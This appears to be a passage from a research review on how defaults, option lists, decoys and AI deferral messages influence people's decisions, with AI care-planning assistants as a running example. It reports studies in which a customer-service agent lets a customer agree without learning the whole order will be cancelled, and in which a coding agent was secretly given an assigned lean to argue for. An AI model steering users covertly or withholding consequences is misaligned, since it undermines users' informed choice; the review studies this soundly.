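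In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) reject the idea of an average nudge altogether. The largest effect on food choice in the data came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when they were served bigger portions. Averaging that effect with the effect of a vegetarian menu's layout, they argue, produces a number that describes neither. They also suggest that the usual bias may be reversed for defaults, because researchers see little point in showing once more that defaults work.

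Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traces the near-zero averages to a statistical assumption. The correction models assume that the true effects of different nudges follow a bell curve. Because 91% of the published estimates are positive and many are small, the fitted curves are centred near zero, which implies many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired. The same data could also mean that most nudges do little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. The post calculates average effects of 0.26 and 0.44 from the positive half of the fitted curves. This is weaker support than it seems, because the positive half of any bell curve has a positive average, even when the curve is centred on zero.

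Results from outside the journals suggest that published studies overstate the effects of nudges to some extent. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) describes a comparison between published experiments and 126 trials by two American nudge units, teams that test such changes for governments. The published experiments reported an average effect of 8.7 percentage points, while the nudge units' trials averaged 1.4 points. Selective publication could not affect the nudge units' average because the researchers had access to every trial. But this comparison again averages over many kinds of nudges.

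The 0.68 figure is therefore probably too high for defaults in general, though nobody has established by how much. The two American trials are a better guide for end-of-life forms. The second had nearly three times as many completed forms as the first and found a somewhat smaller gap, as often happens when a small early study overstates a real effect.

### Telling people about the default

An obvious remedy is to tell people that someone has set a default. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this with hypothetical directives in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*. Their participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and *New York Times* readers, about 50 years old on average. Everyone received a form with either comfort care or life extension already marked. Some read beforehand that the researchers had divided participants into two groups with opposite marks. Others read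 this only after completing the form. Everyone then completed a second form with no marks.

The marks barely affected the overall goal. Between 78% and 82% chose comfort on the first form, whatever the default and whether or not they had a warning. The answers about five specific treatments, such as dialysis, moved much more. On average, these shares chose the comfort option:

| When people answered | Comfort marked | Life extension marked | Gap in points |
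|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 |
| Second, unmarked form, after a late warning | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 |

The warning removed any reason to see the default as a recommendation, since participants knew that others had the opposite one. The second form also removed most of the effort of switching, because everyone had to fill it in. A gap of about 10 points remained in both cases. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the first form may have led participants to think of reasons for the marked answer, or that participants may not have wanted to reconsider or contradict themselves.

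The researchers present this as good news because policymakers can be open about defaults and still influence people. The same result is discouraging for someone who wants the answer to be the patient's own, because the warning cuts the gap from 17 points to 10 but leaves more than half of the effect in place.

Later research gives no reason to expect more from disclosure. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications, most of them about defaults. Nudges that came with an explanation changed behaviour slightly more than unexplained ones (g = 0.12, a measure almost identical to d). This advantage is doubtful, because corrections for publication bias gave estimates from −0.09 to 0.40, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies that included a group without a nudge. Some of the explanations also openly asked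 participants to help the researchers. Nearly all the studies took place online or in a laboratory, with little or nothing at stake. Even so, the evidence does not support the idea that defaults work only when people are unaware of them.

The effect of disclosing a pre-filled answer depends largely on what the disclosure says. If the care-planning assistant tells the daughter that it ticked the residence because of the risk of falls, it makes its implied recommendation explicit. This is an improvement because she can argue with the reason, but she may also find it persuasive. If the assistant tells her that the tick is arbitrary, it removes the recommendation, and the agency might as well remove the tick.

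### Asking without a default

Requiring an active choice means leaving every box empty. The standard forms in the American trials came close to this, and they did not discourage people from completing them. In the 2020 trial, 55% of patients given the unmarked form returned a valid directive, compared with 51% of those given the form pre-filled for comfort care and 55% of those given the form pre-filled for life extension.

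A form with empty boxes still has a default outcome. If a patient marks nothing, relatives and doctors decide, and Halpern and colleagues note that hospitals tend to prolong life unless someone asks them not to. An AI system can require an answer before continuing, but then the default is delay, which usually suits one option better than another. Leaving the boxes empty also doesn't remove the effect of wording. Nothing was pre-selected in the British experiment, but answers still differed by 19 points when the wording included "refuse".

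A prompt to "take your time" is unlikely to be enough to undo the influence of a form. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* reports a randomised trial in which some seriously ill hospital patients were encouraged to deliberate, while others had to answer by intuition. The two groups' choices about life support did not differ. Perhaps the patients already knew what they wanted, or perhaps deliberation gave them nothing new to base a choice on.

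Halpern and colleagues also consider replacing forms with structured conversations between patients, families and doctors, but doubt that there are enough trained clinicians to hold them. An AI system could hold as many of these conversations as people wanted, but it would also word every question in them, and so make many more wording choices than a form's designers do.

### Whether a movable answer is a weak preference

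Halpern and colleagues conclude from the 2013 trial that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life. Two months after the phone call, patients were about equally satisfied with their planning whichever form they had received, with average ratings above 4.5 out of 5. On this view, the default mostly influenced people with no strong preference, and it did little harm because their answers were constructed preferences, formed while answering, and there was no earlier wish to override. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, lends this some support by reporting that nudges work better when the person already wanted the option.

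Hodges and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of result. Because the British wording changed people's answers, they worry that it leads some people to make choices that do not match their preferences. The change alone does not show which conclusion is right, because people answer differently on different forms both when they have no preference and when one of the forms fails to capture the preference they have.

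Participants in the study by Loewenstein and colleagues were firm about wanting comfort but easily swayed on dialysis and ventilators. This suggests that someone may know what she cares about without knowing which treatments serve it. A default on dialysis can then work against something she strongly wants, even though her answer about dialysis is easy to change. This may not hold for everyone, since the defaults in the two American trials with seriously ill patients also changed which overall goal patients chose.

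People can also be easy to sway because both options matter a great deal to them. Sartre's student cared about both staying with his mother and going to war, and a small influence might have decided his choice. The satisfaction scores cannot show that the pre-filled answers did no harm, because patients rated only their planning, and most had not yet received the care that followed from it.

Dung discusses a related defence of nudging, that a weaker influence does less harm, and replies that several objections to nudging are just as strong when its effect is small. If it is wrong to steer patients without telling them, it is wrong whether the form sways 1% of them or 30%. The defence also assumes that whoever sets the default means well. A hospital might pre-select comfort care to spare patients pain or to save money on intensive care, and the same patients would go along with it either way.

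## Showing or hiding the alternatives an agent did not take

Even when a question has no preselected answer and describes each option fairly, the choice of which options to include can influence the answer. People rarely choose something that isn't on the list, and the list also affects how they choose among the options on it.

### A third option that hardly anyone picks

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between products described by two features. For example, one six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and was rated 50 out of 100 for quality, while another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Which is better depends on how much the buyer cares about quality. The researchers could add a third beer that also cost $1.80 but was rated only 40. This beer is clearly worse than the first but not clearly worse than the second, because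 the second costs more. Psychologists call such an option a decoy.

The students picked the decoys only about 2% of the time. Yet across six kinds of product, adding a decoy raised the share of the option that was better than it by an average of 9 percentage points. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The effect was only 3 points when the same students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, possibly because many of them repeated their earlier answers.

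These results violate a condition called regularity, which most theories of choice had assumed. If list B contains everything on list A plus something more, then for any option x on list A,

P(x chosen from A) ≥ P(x chosen from B).

Under regularity, adding a new option can make people choose an existing option less often, but not more often. Like description invariance, regularity can be tested on value questions because the test doesn't require a right answer. Someone who would pay extra for a better beer has no obvious reason to change her mind when the shop adds a bad, cheap one.

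Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, repeated the experiment with 372 students and different beers. One cost $1.90 and was rated 65, and the other cost $2.80 and was rated 75.

| Third beer on the list | Share choosing the $1.90 beer |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| $2.20, rating 65 (worse than the $1.90 beer) | 43% |
| $3.10, rating 75 (worse than the $2.80 beer) | 19% |

Simonson suggests that people who are unsure what they prefer look for a reason to choose, and that they can find one when an option is clearly better than another on the list. Decoys had a stronger effect on students who expected to have to justify their choices to the class, which fits this explanation. If it is right, decoys should matter most on hard value questions, where people are often unsure and may have to explain themselves to relatives or colleagues.

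### The middle of the range

The same study found that people chose an option more often when it was in the middle of the range. When a $299 television was the cheapest on the list, 23% of the students chose it, compared with 48% when the list also included a $146 television with a much poorer picture. Across five kinds of product, an option's share of choices was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle.

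An added option normally takes some choices from the others, which makes it harder to interpret comparisons between choices made with and without it. Simonson avoided this problem in a study of apartment choices by describing a third apartment that nobody could choose. Students compared an apartment 11 miles away in very good condition with one 6 miles away in worse condition, and half chose the nearer one. When they also read about an unavailable apartment 1 mile away in even worse condition, 66% chose the one 6 miles away. An AI system could have a similar effect by mentioning an option only to say that it is unavailable.

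Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, attribute the appeal of the middle option to extremeness aversion. They argue that people compare the listed options with each other and give disadvantages more weight than advantages of the same size, much as losses outweigh gains in prospect theory. An option at either end of the range has a large disadvantage on one feature, while the middle option has only small ones.

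A list can also contain useful information, and people may be right to respond to it. Simonson and Tversky give the example of a shopper who sees several computers on which extra memory is expensive, and can reasonably conclude that a lower price for memory on another computer is a good deal. But this does not explain their experiment with gifts of cash and coupons for books or CDs, one of which a randomly chosen participant would actually receive. Participants first saw gifts that exchanged a coupon for either $5 or $15 in cash, which gave them no information about how much they would enjoy a book. All of them then chose between gifts in which an extra coupon meant $10 less in cash. Of those who had first seen the $5 rate, 73% chose the gift with more cash, compared with only 47% of those who had first seen the $15 rate.

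All of these experiments used consumer products, and most of the participants were students. The results do not show how large the effects would be on a moral question or with a list written by an AI system. The choices resemble value questions in one respect, since people had to weigh one good thing against another with no fixed rule for how much of one was worth giving up for the other.

### Alternatives people do not think of

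An AI agent that finishes a task by itself usually presents a single result. The user can reject it, but has to work out what else the agent could have done. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent assumes all the children live in the state. The teacher checks its steps, confirms the price matches the website and buys the tickets, then has to pay a surcharge on arrival. The price was correct for some school groups but not for hers, and she didn't know that residency mattered.

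The researchers tested whether showing alternatives would help. They recruited 48 people who knew some statistics and gave each of them two questions, one about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and one about fights between capuchin monkeys. Experts had already specified a range of defensible analyses for each question, and the researchers used nine of them, with results that ran from positive to negative. For one question, participants saw only the analysis with the highest or the lowest result. For the other, they saw either three analyses (the highest, the median and the lowest) or all nine. They gave an estimate before and after, from which the researchers calculated

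weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the result, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Participants who saw alternatives gave extreme results about 0.28 less weight, and their final estimates were closer to the median of the nine. They also spent 138 seconds longer on the display and found the task more demanding. Their uncertainty, measured by the range of values they considered plausible, barely increased.

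When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative, such as a different statistical model. Another ten wanted to change something but did not say what they would change it to. This suggests that an invitation to object, or a free-text "Other" box, will mostly help people who already have an alternative in mind.

People's estimates improved partly because of the study's design. The single result was always extreme, so almost any wider selection would have drawn people towards the middle. Five participants said they settled on the median, which looks a lot like the compromise effect in Simonson's experiments. The median of several defensible analyses may be a sensible guess about affairs or monkeys, but there is no similar reason to think the middle of several defensible moral positions is the best one.

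Showing nine analyses had slightly more effect than showing three, but the difference could be due to chance, so a short list may be nearly as good. The researchers could pick the highest, median and lowest results for the short list because all nine were on a single numerical scale. Care arrangements or career plans have no such scale, so whoever picks three of them has to decide which differences matter.

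### Decisions the agent made without asking

Agents also make many smaller choices as they work. In interviews for *Atlas* (2026), a study of researchers who use long-running agents, one researcher described "forks in the road" where the agent could have made any of five decisions and silently picked one, although the choice was a matter of taste. Another researcher, whose agent sometimes listed the possible decisions with reasons, reported following its top recommendation 80% of the time. That is one person's estimate, and the recommendations may have been good, but the agent's ranking may still have settled many of the decisions technically left to the researcher.

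*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, tested Sidecar, a second chat window next to the agent's own. While the agent is still working, Sidecar reads what it is doing and lists choices that the user's instructions didn't cover. If a user asks for an app to organise a potluck dinner, for instance, Sidecar may point out that the agent has chosen a formula for how many dishes the guests will need. It also suggests ideas that neither the user nor the agent has raised, such as keeping track of allergies.

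Sixteen employees of a large technology company did two tasks each, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web applications. Afterwards, they rated each session on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of (median rating) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand (median rating) | 2.5 | 5.0 |
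| Share of waiting time spent away from the agent's tab | 35% | 13% |
| Median wait for the agent | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |

The agent took about as long with Sidecar as without it, so the main drawback was the effort Sidecar required. One participant said it kept producing new suggestions while she was still thinking about the last one. Participants opened 40% of the suggestions, and six noticed a decision they didn't want before the agent had finished. One of them stopped to change the game the agent was building. Without Sidecar, the same person hadn't understood what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared.

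The study cannot separate the effect of revealing the agent's decisions from the effects of the extra ideas or of having a second assistant to talk to. Five participants also said that novelty had made them more engaged. Sidecar reveals choices the agent would otherwise have hidden, but it has to select which ones to show. A designer with no coding background saw points about an algorithm that she was happy to leave to the agent, but she wanted to know where the spacing and the font came from. On a value question, a tool like this would have to select the decisions the user might care about, and it could easily miss those the agent had treated as technical.

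### Whether service agents tell users what they can do

In customer service, an agent often knows rules that the customer doesn't. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studies what agents tell users before the users make a decision. In one example, a customer wants to cancel a garden hose that is part of a larger order, but the shop's system can cancel only the whole order. One agent explains this, and the customer decides to keep everything. Another agent, which has to reason privately before each step, asks only for confirmation and a reason. The customer agrees without learning that the other items will be cancelled too, so the agent has in effect offered to cancel only the hose, which the system can't do.

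The researchers compared 214 failed attempts at shop and airline tasks with successful attempts at the same tasks. They looked for five kinds of information, including the available options, any constraints on them and corrections of the customer's mistaken beliefs. Failed attempts most often lacked corrections and constraints, and least often lacked options. When the researchers added the missing information to the agent's message and let the conversation continue, the agent's first change to the order or booking became correct in 11.7% of the cases where it had been wrong, compared with 6.1% when they only made the message longer. Final success rates were similar, at 20% and 19%, because agents could still make mistakes later.

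The study found few missing options, but its method may have undercounted them. It recorded only whether a message contained a given kind of information, so a message that listed two of three options would probably have counted as disclosing them. It also could not detect an option that both the failed and the successful attempt had left out. Another language model played the customer throughout, so the study doesn't show how people would have reacted.

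### When fewer options lead to better decisions

People with too many options can make worse decisions, and in the wildfire game studied by Straitouri and colleagues, players did better when an AI agent ruled out some of their moves. The forest is a grid of 100 squares, and at each step the player puts out the fire in one burning square. The agent rates every possible move, and the system rescales the ratings so that the best move gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Apart from a little random noise, the rule is to allow a move if

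rating ≥ 1 − ε.

If ε is 0, the player can make only the agent's top-rated move, and if ε is 1, every move is allowed. Results were best at about 0.1. The agent playing alone did far better than people without help, so much of the benefit probably came from blocking bad moves. But players who chose from the narrowed set scored 2.3% higher than the agent alone, which suggests that their own judgment also contributed.

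This is good evidence that narrowing can help, but the method depends on the score in two ways. The agent learned to rate moves from a reward that fell each time a square caught fire, and the researchers found the best ε by comparing players' results at different settings, over 16,000 games in all. Without a score, they could still have narrowed the set, but they could not have told whether this led to better choices or only to choices the agent agreed with. The researchers describe the game as a toy and call for tests on real decisions.

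The players also shared the goal of saving the forest. On a value question, people may disagree about the goal, but the options can't be rated without assuming one. Suppose the care-planning assistant rated the father's three possible arrangements only by his yearly risk of a serious fall, which is 2% in the residence, 4% at home with a night carer and 10% at home alone. After rescaling, the ratings would be 1, 0.75 and 0. With ε at 0.1, the daughter would see only the residence. At 0.3 she would also see the night carer, but not her father's present arrangement, living at home alone. If the assistant instead rated the options by how much of his life he could continue to spend at home, the same rule would probably drop the residence.

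The game also showed players the moves they could not make, in a faded colour. The daughter would not know that a night carer was possible. Greying out that option and giving a reason, such as "not covered by this agency", would let her ask about it or look elsewhere. It could also influence her choice between the other two options, as the unavailable apartment did in Simonson's experiment, but would at least tell her something she might need to know.

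If one residence is worse than another in every way that matters, the assistant can leave it out without weighing safety against independence. This also removes a possible decoy. But the assistant needs to know everything that matters to the family. A residence that costs more and has a higher risk of falls may still be the right one if the father's oldest friend lives there.

Adding the night carer to the list could itself affect the daughter's choice. It would be the middle option, since it keeps her father at home and removes most of the extra risk. If she chose it, no one could tell from her answer alone whether she did so because it suited him best or partly because it looked like a compromise.

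## Telling people that the machine has deferred

Designers can also use a deferral message to tell people that the system assessed the case before deferring, or to show them the answer it would have given. They might do this simply to be open, but experiments with animal photographs and hospital patients suggest that either disclosure can change people's answers.

### Four messages about the same photographs

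Bondi and colleagues tested whether people judge deferred cases as they would any others. They showed 198 online participants 80 wildlife photographs each, all deferred by the researchers' model, and asked whether each one contained an animal. This was hard to judge when the animal was small and far away.

Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The researchers made the messages by showing or hiding two facts, namely that the model had deferred and what it guessed. They matched photographs to messages at random. Participants gave the following shares of correct answers (the figures in the right-hand column follow from averages in the paper):

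| | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

The photographs were difficult, given that random guessing would have scored 50%. People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it had guessed. On average, mentioning the deferral raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, and showing the guess lowered it by 2.4.

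Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took a deferral notice as a sign that the photograph was difficult, and concentrated harder. They did not measure how long people looked at each photograph, so this is only a plausible explanation. Participants also didn't know that the model had deferred on all 80 photographs, so they may have assumed that the ones without a notice were ordinary.

### Anchoring on the model's guess

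Anchoring is the tendency of people's answers to move towards a number or answer they have already seen. In this experiment, the model's guess was an unreliable anchor, because the researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right about exactly half of them. The model had been right in nine of the participants' ten practice examples, so they had little reason to expect this.

When people saw the model's guess without being told that it had deferred, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on the photographs the model had classified correctly. On the photographs it had misclassified, their accuracy fell by 8.7 points to 41.9%, which is worse than chance.

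The wrong guesses may have swayed more people because more people disagreed with them to begin with, rather than because they were more convincing. Without seeing the guess, people agreed with the model 69.6% of the time where it was right and 44.9% of the time where it was wrong. That left about 30 in 100 people who could be won over to a correct guess and 55 in 100 who could be won over to a wrong one. In both cases, seeing the guess changed the minds of roughly one in six of them on balance.

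A wrong guess lowered accuracy much less when people were also told that the model had deferred. Accuracy on those photographs then stayed close to 50%, as it did when people saw no guess. Knowing about the deferral apparently led people to discount the guess.

The researchers also measured the influence of the guess directly, with what they call a conformity score. For each photograph,

conformity = share agreeing with the guess when they see it − share agreeing when they see neither the guess nor the deferral.

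Conformity averaged 0.08, so the guess changed about 8 answers in 100 on balance. Participants answered on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present", which also measured their confidence. Conformity was 0.116 when they were less confident and 0.045 when they were more confident.

Bondi and colleagues had expected this because earlier research found that people rely more on someone else's judgment when they are less confident in their own. That is often sensible, since someone who can clearly see a zebra doesn't need a guess. A simpler reason may be that a small push can move someone near the middle of the scale to the other side without changing a confident person's answer. The researchers also didn't make people sure or unsure at random. Unsure answers probably came more often from the hardest photographs, so something about those photographs could explain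 part of the difference.

A machine's answer can also make people less willing to leave a question open. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, wrote questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, participants almost stopped suspending judgment, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, but were nearly twice as confident. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made them more cautious, but they still suspended judgment far less often than people without AI. On a value question, "I don't know yet" may be the most accurate description of what a person thinks, and a system that shows its own answer could make people less likely to say it.

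### Clinicians and a model that "defers to you"

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested a deferral message on 259 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in nine US states. Each read the records of nine hospital patients who had trouble breathing. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lung disease) were likely causes, and chose among treatments for these conditions. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none.

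All the clinicians assessed the first three patients without help, then six more with an AI model's scores for each condition. The researchers had picked out 28 of the model's predictions with an accuracy of only 10%. One randomly chosen group of clinicians saw all the predictions. For the other group, the system replaced those 28 with the words "the model defers to you". The results below cover only the conditions those 28 predictions were about.

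| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Model "defers to you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients who did not need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
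| False diagnoses, among patients without the condition | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its original level, restored part of the treatment accuracy, and brought unnecessary treatment back down. But clinicians who read that the model had deferred failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Overall accuracy doesn't show this increase, which matters because leaving pneumonia untreated can be much worse than giving a patient unnecessary antibiotics.

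The estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for treatment accuracy without AI, for instance, runs from 47% to 75%. The order of the cases is also a problem, because everyone assessed the first three patients without AI. Missed treatments were about as common in the group that saw the wrong predictions as in the group that read the deferral message, so some of the increase could come from tiredness or something else that changed after the third patient. A group that assessed all nine patients without AI would have helped rule this out.

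Physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have less medical training than doctors, seemed to follow the wrong predictions more. Their treatment accuracy fell from 66% to 48%, while doctors' fell from 62% to 52%. Unsure people also conformed more in the wildlife study, but Jabbour and colleagues had too few participants to test the difference between the two groups.

### Reading an opinion into silence

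Clinicians had to confirm that they knew what a deferral meant before they saw any. The correct answer was that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and was choosing not to give its input. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may still have taken the deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition.

The diagnosis figures fit this explanation well. If clinicians took a deferral as a weak "no", they would diagnose the condition less often, both in patients who had it and in patients who did not. Both rates fell by 7 points, although neither change was statistically significant. The treatment figures fit less well, because a weak "no" should also have reduced unnecessary treatment, which hardly changed.

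Alternatively, the scores still on the screen may have drawn clinicians' attention to the other conditions. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may think mainly about the heart. This could produce the same errors as reading the deferral as a "no", and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Jabbour and colleagues also found that deferral made cases seem slightly harder, averaging 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI. They suggest that clinicians may have switched to slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. But that doesn't explain why the additional errors were missed treatments rather than unnecessary ones.

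Two decades earlier, researchers had seen people interpret the absence of output from a machine. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. When the software had put no marks on an X-ray showing cancer, readers who used it made the right decision, to call the patient back, in 21% of cases. Other readers who saw the same X-rays without the software did so in 46%. Excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays, the figures were 33% and 54%.

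The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and readers without the software also did somewhat better on cancers that the software had marked correctly (90% against 81%). Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between the readers. But the gap was much wider for the unmarked cancers, which suggests that the lack of marks also mattered.

Readers had some reason to find the lack of marks reassuring. In an earlier evaluation, this software had placed about two marks per case, so an X-ray without any stood out. When healthy patients' X-rays had no marks, readers with the software were right 94% of the time, compared with 88% for readers without it. Alberdi and colleagues accept that relying on the lack of marks could be rational. But the software was meant to point out areas worth examining, and readers seem to have used it as a second opinion on whether the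 patient had cancer.

Newer software has not removed the problem. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a *Radiology* study by Taib and colleagues. Radiologists using AI detected 39% of the cancers it had missed, compared with 71% for radiologists working without it. Eye tracking suggested that those with AI searched the images of these cancers a little less actively.

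Users of mammography software usually have to work out for themselves what the lack of a mark means. The clinicians in the hospital study saw an explicit message and took a quiz about its meaning, but a deferral may still have influenced them. A disclaimer might therefore not be enough to stop people from inferring an opinion when the machine hasn't given one.

This could cause a particular difficulty for systems that answer factual questions and defer on values. Suppose the care-planning assistant gives figures for the father's risk of falling and his risk of forgetting his medication, but leaves his daughter to decide how much his attachment to the house should count. If she responds as some clinicians may have done, she will give less weight to his attachment, the one consideration the assistant left to her judgment. No experiment has tested this, but such an effect would undermine the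 purpose of deferring, which is to respect people's values.

### Effects on other questions

Declining to answer one question can also change how people treat the system's later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had two good options and several clearly worse ones. The AI advised some participants on every decision and showed others "No advice available" on two of them. On the last two decisions, it advised everyone, and it recommended the other good option to anyone who had already picked a good one.

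Among the 30% or so who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% of answers followed this final advice when the AI had sometimes been silent, compared with 38.2% when it had always advised. Among the others, the figure was 68.1% when the AI had sometimes been silent and 73.4% when it had always advised, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people who feel expert get tired of weighing constant advice against their own judgment, and that occasional silence gives them a rest.

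The AI's silence may not be the only cause of this effect. On two earlier decisions, the AI recommended the alternative good option to the group that always received advice, even if their own choice was already fine. This may have put confident people off the AI. The researchers had also told the other group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be beneficial, which makes the advice sound more valuable, although the silences were random. Still, an AI system that sometimes defers could have more influence over confident users when it does make a recommendation.

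People's answers may also depend on which other cases the system passes to them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral methods tend to pass on the kinds of cases that were rare in their training data. On one set of chest X-rays, methods that deferred about 10% of all cases deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer category.

To see whether such a skewed selection affects people, the researchers asked 226 participants to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. The pictures all came from the same collection, but the share of smooth galaxies varied. Participants recognised 72% of smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. Pesenti and colleagues think that people who have given the same answer many times in a row begin to doubt it and switch, as students do when every answer in a multiple-choice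 test seems to be "B". If something similar happens with value questions, a family that has agreed to several safety measures in a row might refuse the next one partly because it has already said yes so many times.

### From unsure raters to undecided moral judges

These experiments show that a deferral message influences people's decisions, but not how it influences their value judgments. A photograph either contains an animal or doesn't, and a panel of doctors had established which conditions each hospital patient had. The financial decisions are a little closer to value questions, since someone who moves from one good option to another isn't correcting a mistake, but the researchers still decided in advance which options were good. Studying influence where no correct answer exists requires separate experiments, such as those with analysts whose AI agent has an assigned opinion.

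The wildlife study might suggest that people who are undecided on a moral question are the most likely to follow a machine's view. They may have few reasons to resist it, and a slight push could change their answer. Simonson's explanation of decoys, that people who are unsure look for a reason to choose, also fits this idea.

But being unsure about a photograph is different from being torn between two values. Someone who can't make out an animal lacks evidence, and a guess from a model that is usually right gives them some. Sartre's student already knows what is at stake, and a machine's opinion gives him no new evidence about his mother or the war. He might ignore it for that reason, or seize on it because it would let him stop agonising. We can't tell from the wildlife study which is more likely.

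An experiment could test whether a notice that the AI has deferred changes how much people follow its view. It would not need correct answers, because the conformity score compares only how often people agree with a machine when they do and do not see its view. Researchers could ask people how sure they are about a moral dilemma some days before the experiment, so that the message cannot affect the confidence they report. They could then randomly assign people to see the dilemma alone, with a notice that the AI has deferred, with the option the AI favours, or with both. They would also have to randomise which option the AI favours, or they might mistake the appeal of one option for the influence of the machine. Recording answers on a scale as well as the final choice would help to show whether undecided people move further or just start closer to the middle.

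*AI says I'm better* (Beretta, 2025) describes a planned study in which some people are told that an AI has deferred to them, with or without an explanation, and others don't know that an AI was involved. The study repeats each condition in a neutral and a high-stakes story. Participants identify noisy images, so the task again has correct answers, but hiding the AI's involvement from some people would be just as useful with moral dilemmas. It would show whether people answer differently merely because they know that a machine has passed the choice to them.

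In the wildlife study, conformity was about two and a half times as high when people were unsure of their answers as when they were confident. If the ratio were similar for moral dilemmas, a system that deferred but still showed its own view would influence undecided people most.

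## Analysts working with an agent that was assigned an opinion

The experiments on deferral messages used tasks with correct answers. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published in October 2026, reports a randomised trial on decisions with more than one defensible answer. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin did the research for Anthropic, which makes the AI agent in the trial, Claude Code, and the model behind it, Claude Opus 4.8.

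### The task and the hidden instructions

The 50 participants practised causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. About 40% of the farms had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it, and considered it worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%. Because farms chose whether to join, those that did may already have differed from those that didn't.

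To estimate the benefit, the analysts had to make four decisions about method. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

- measure productivity as crop yield per hectare, or as yield relative to operating costs
- compare how much the two groups of farms changed over time (a method called difference-in-differences), or compare their levels directly and adjust for other differences between them
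- estimate the effect for the farms that had joined, or for the whole membership
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more

Each choice could move the estimate several percentage points, enough to push it past the board's threshold. Real research also involves many such choices. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a project in which more than 450 researchers reanalysed the data behind 100 published papers. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original effect size, although 74% reached the same conclusion.

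An agent's lean is the option it favours when it presents a choice. In the trial, a virtual coin flip set the lean separately for each analyst and each decision, including the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to bring up its favoured option when the analysis reached that decision and to make the best honest case for it. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none of them suspected that the agent's position was assigned, according to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

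This combines emphasis framing with a recommendation. One analyst might hear why yield per hectare is a sensible measure, while another might hear why costs matter. Both arguments can be sound, so an analyst who changed her mind was not necessarily irrational.

### How a coin flip measures influence

Studies of whether people rely too much on AI usually count how often they accept wrong advice or reject right advice, which requires an answer key. Assigning the agent's opinion at random removes that requirement. Suppose the agent had no influence and 80% of analysts chose yield per hectare. Analysts would agree with the agent 80% of the time when it favoured that measure and 20% of the time when it favoured the other, for an average of 50%. Without influence, the average would be 50% however popular either option was, so a higher average is evidence of influence.

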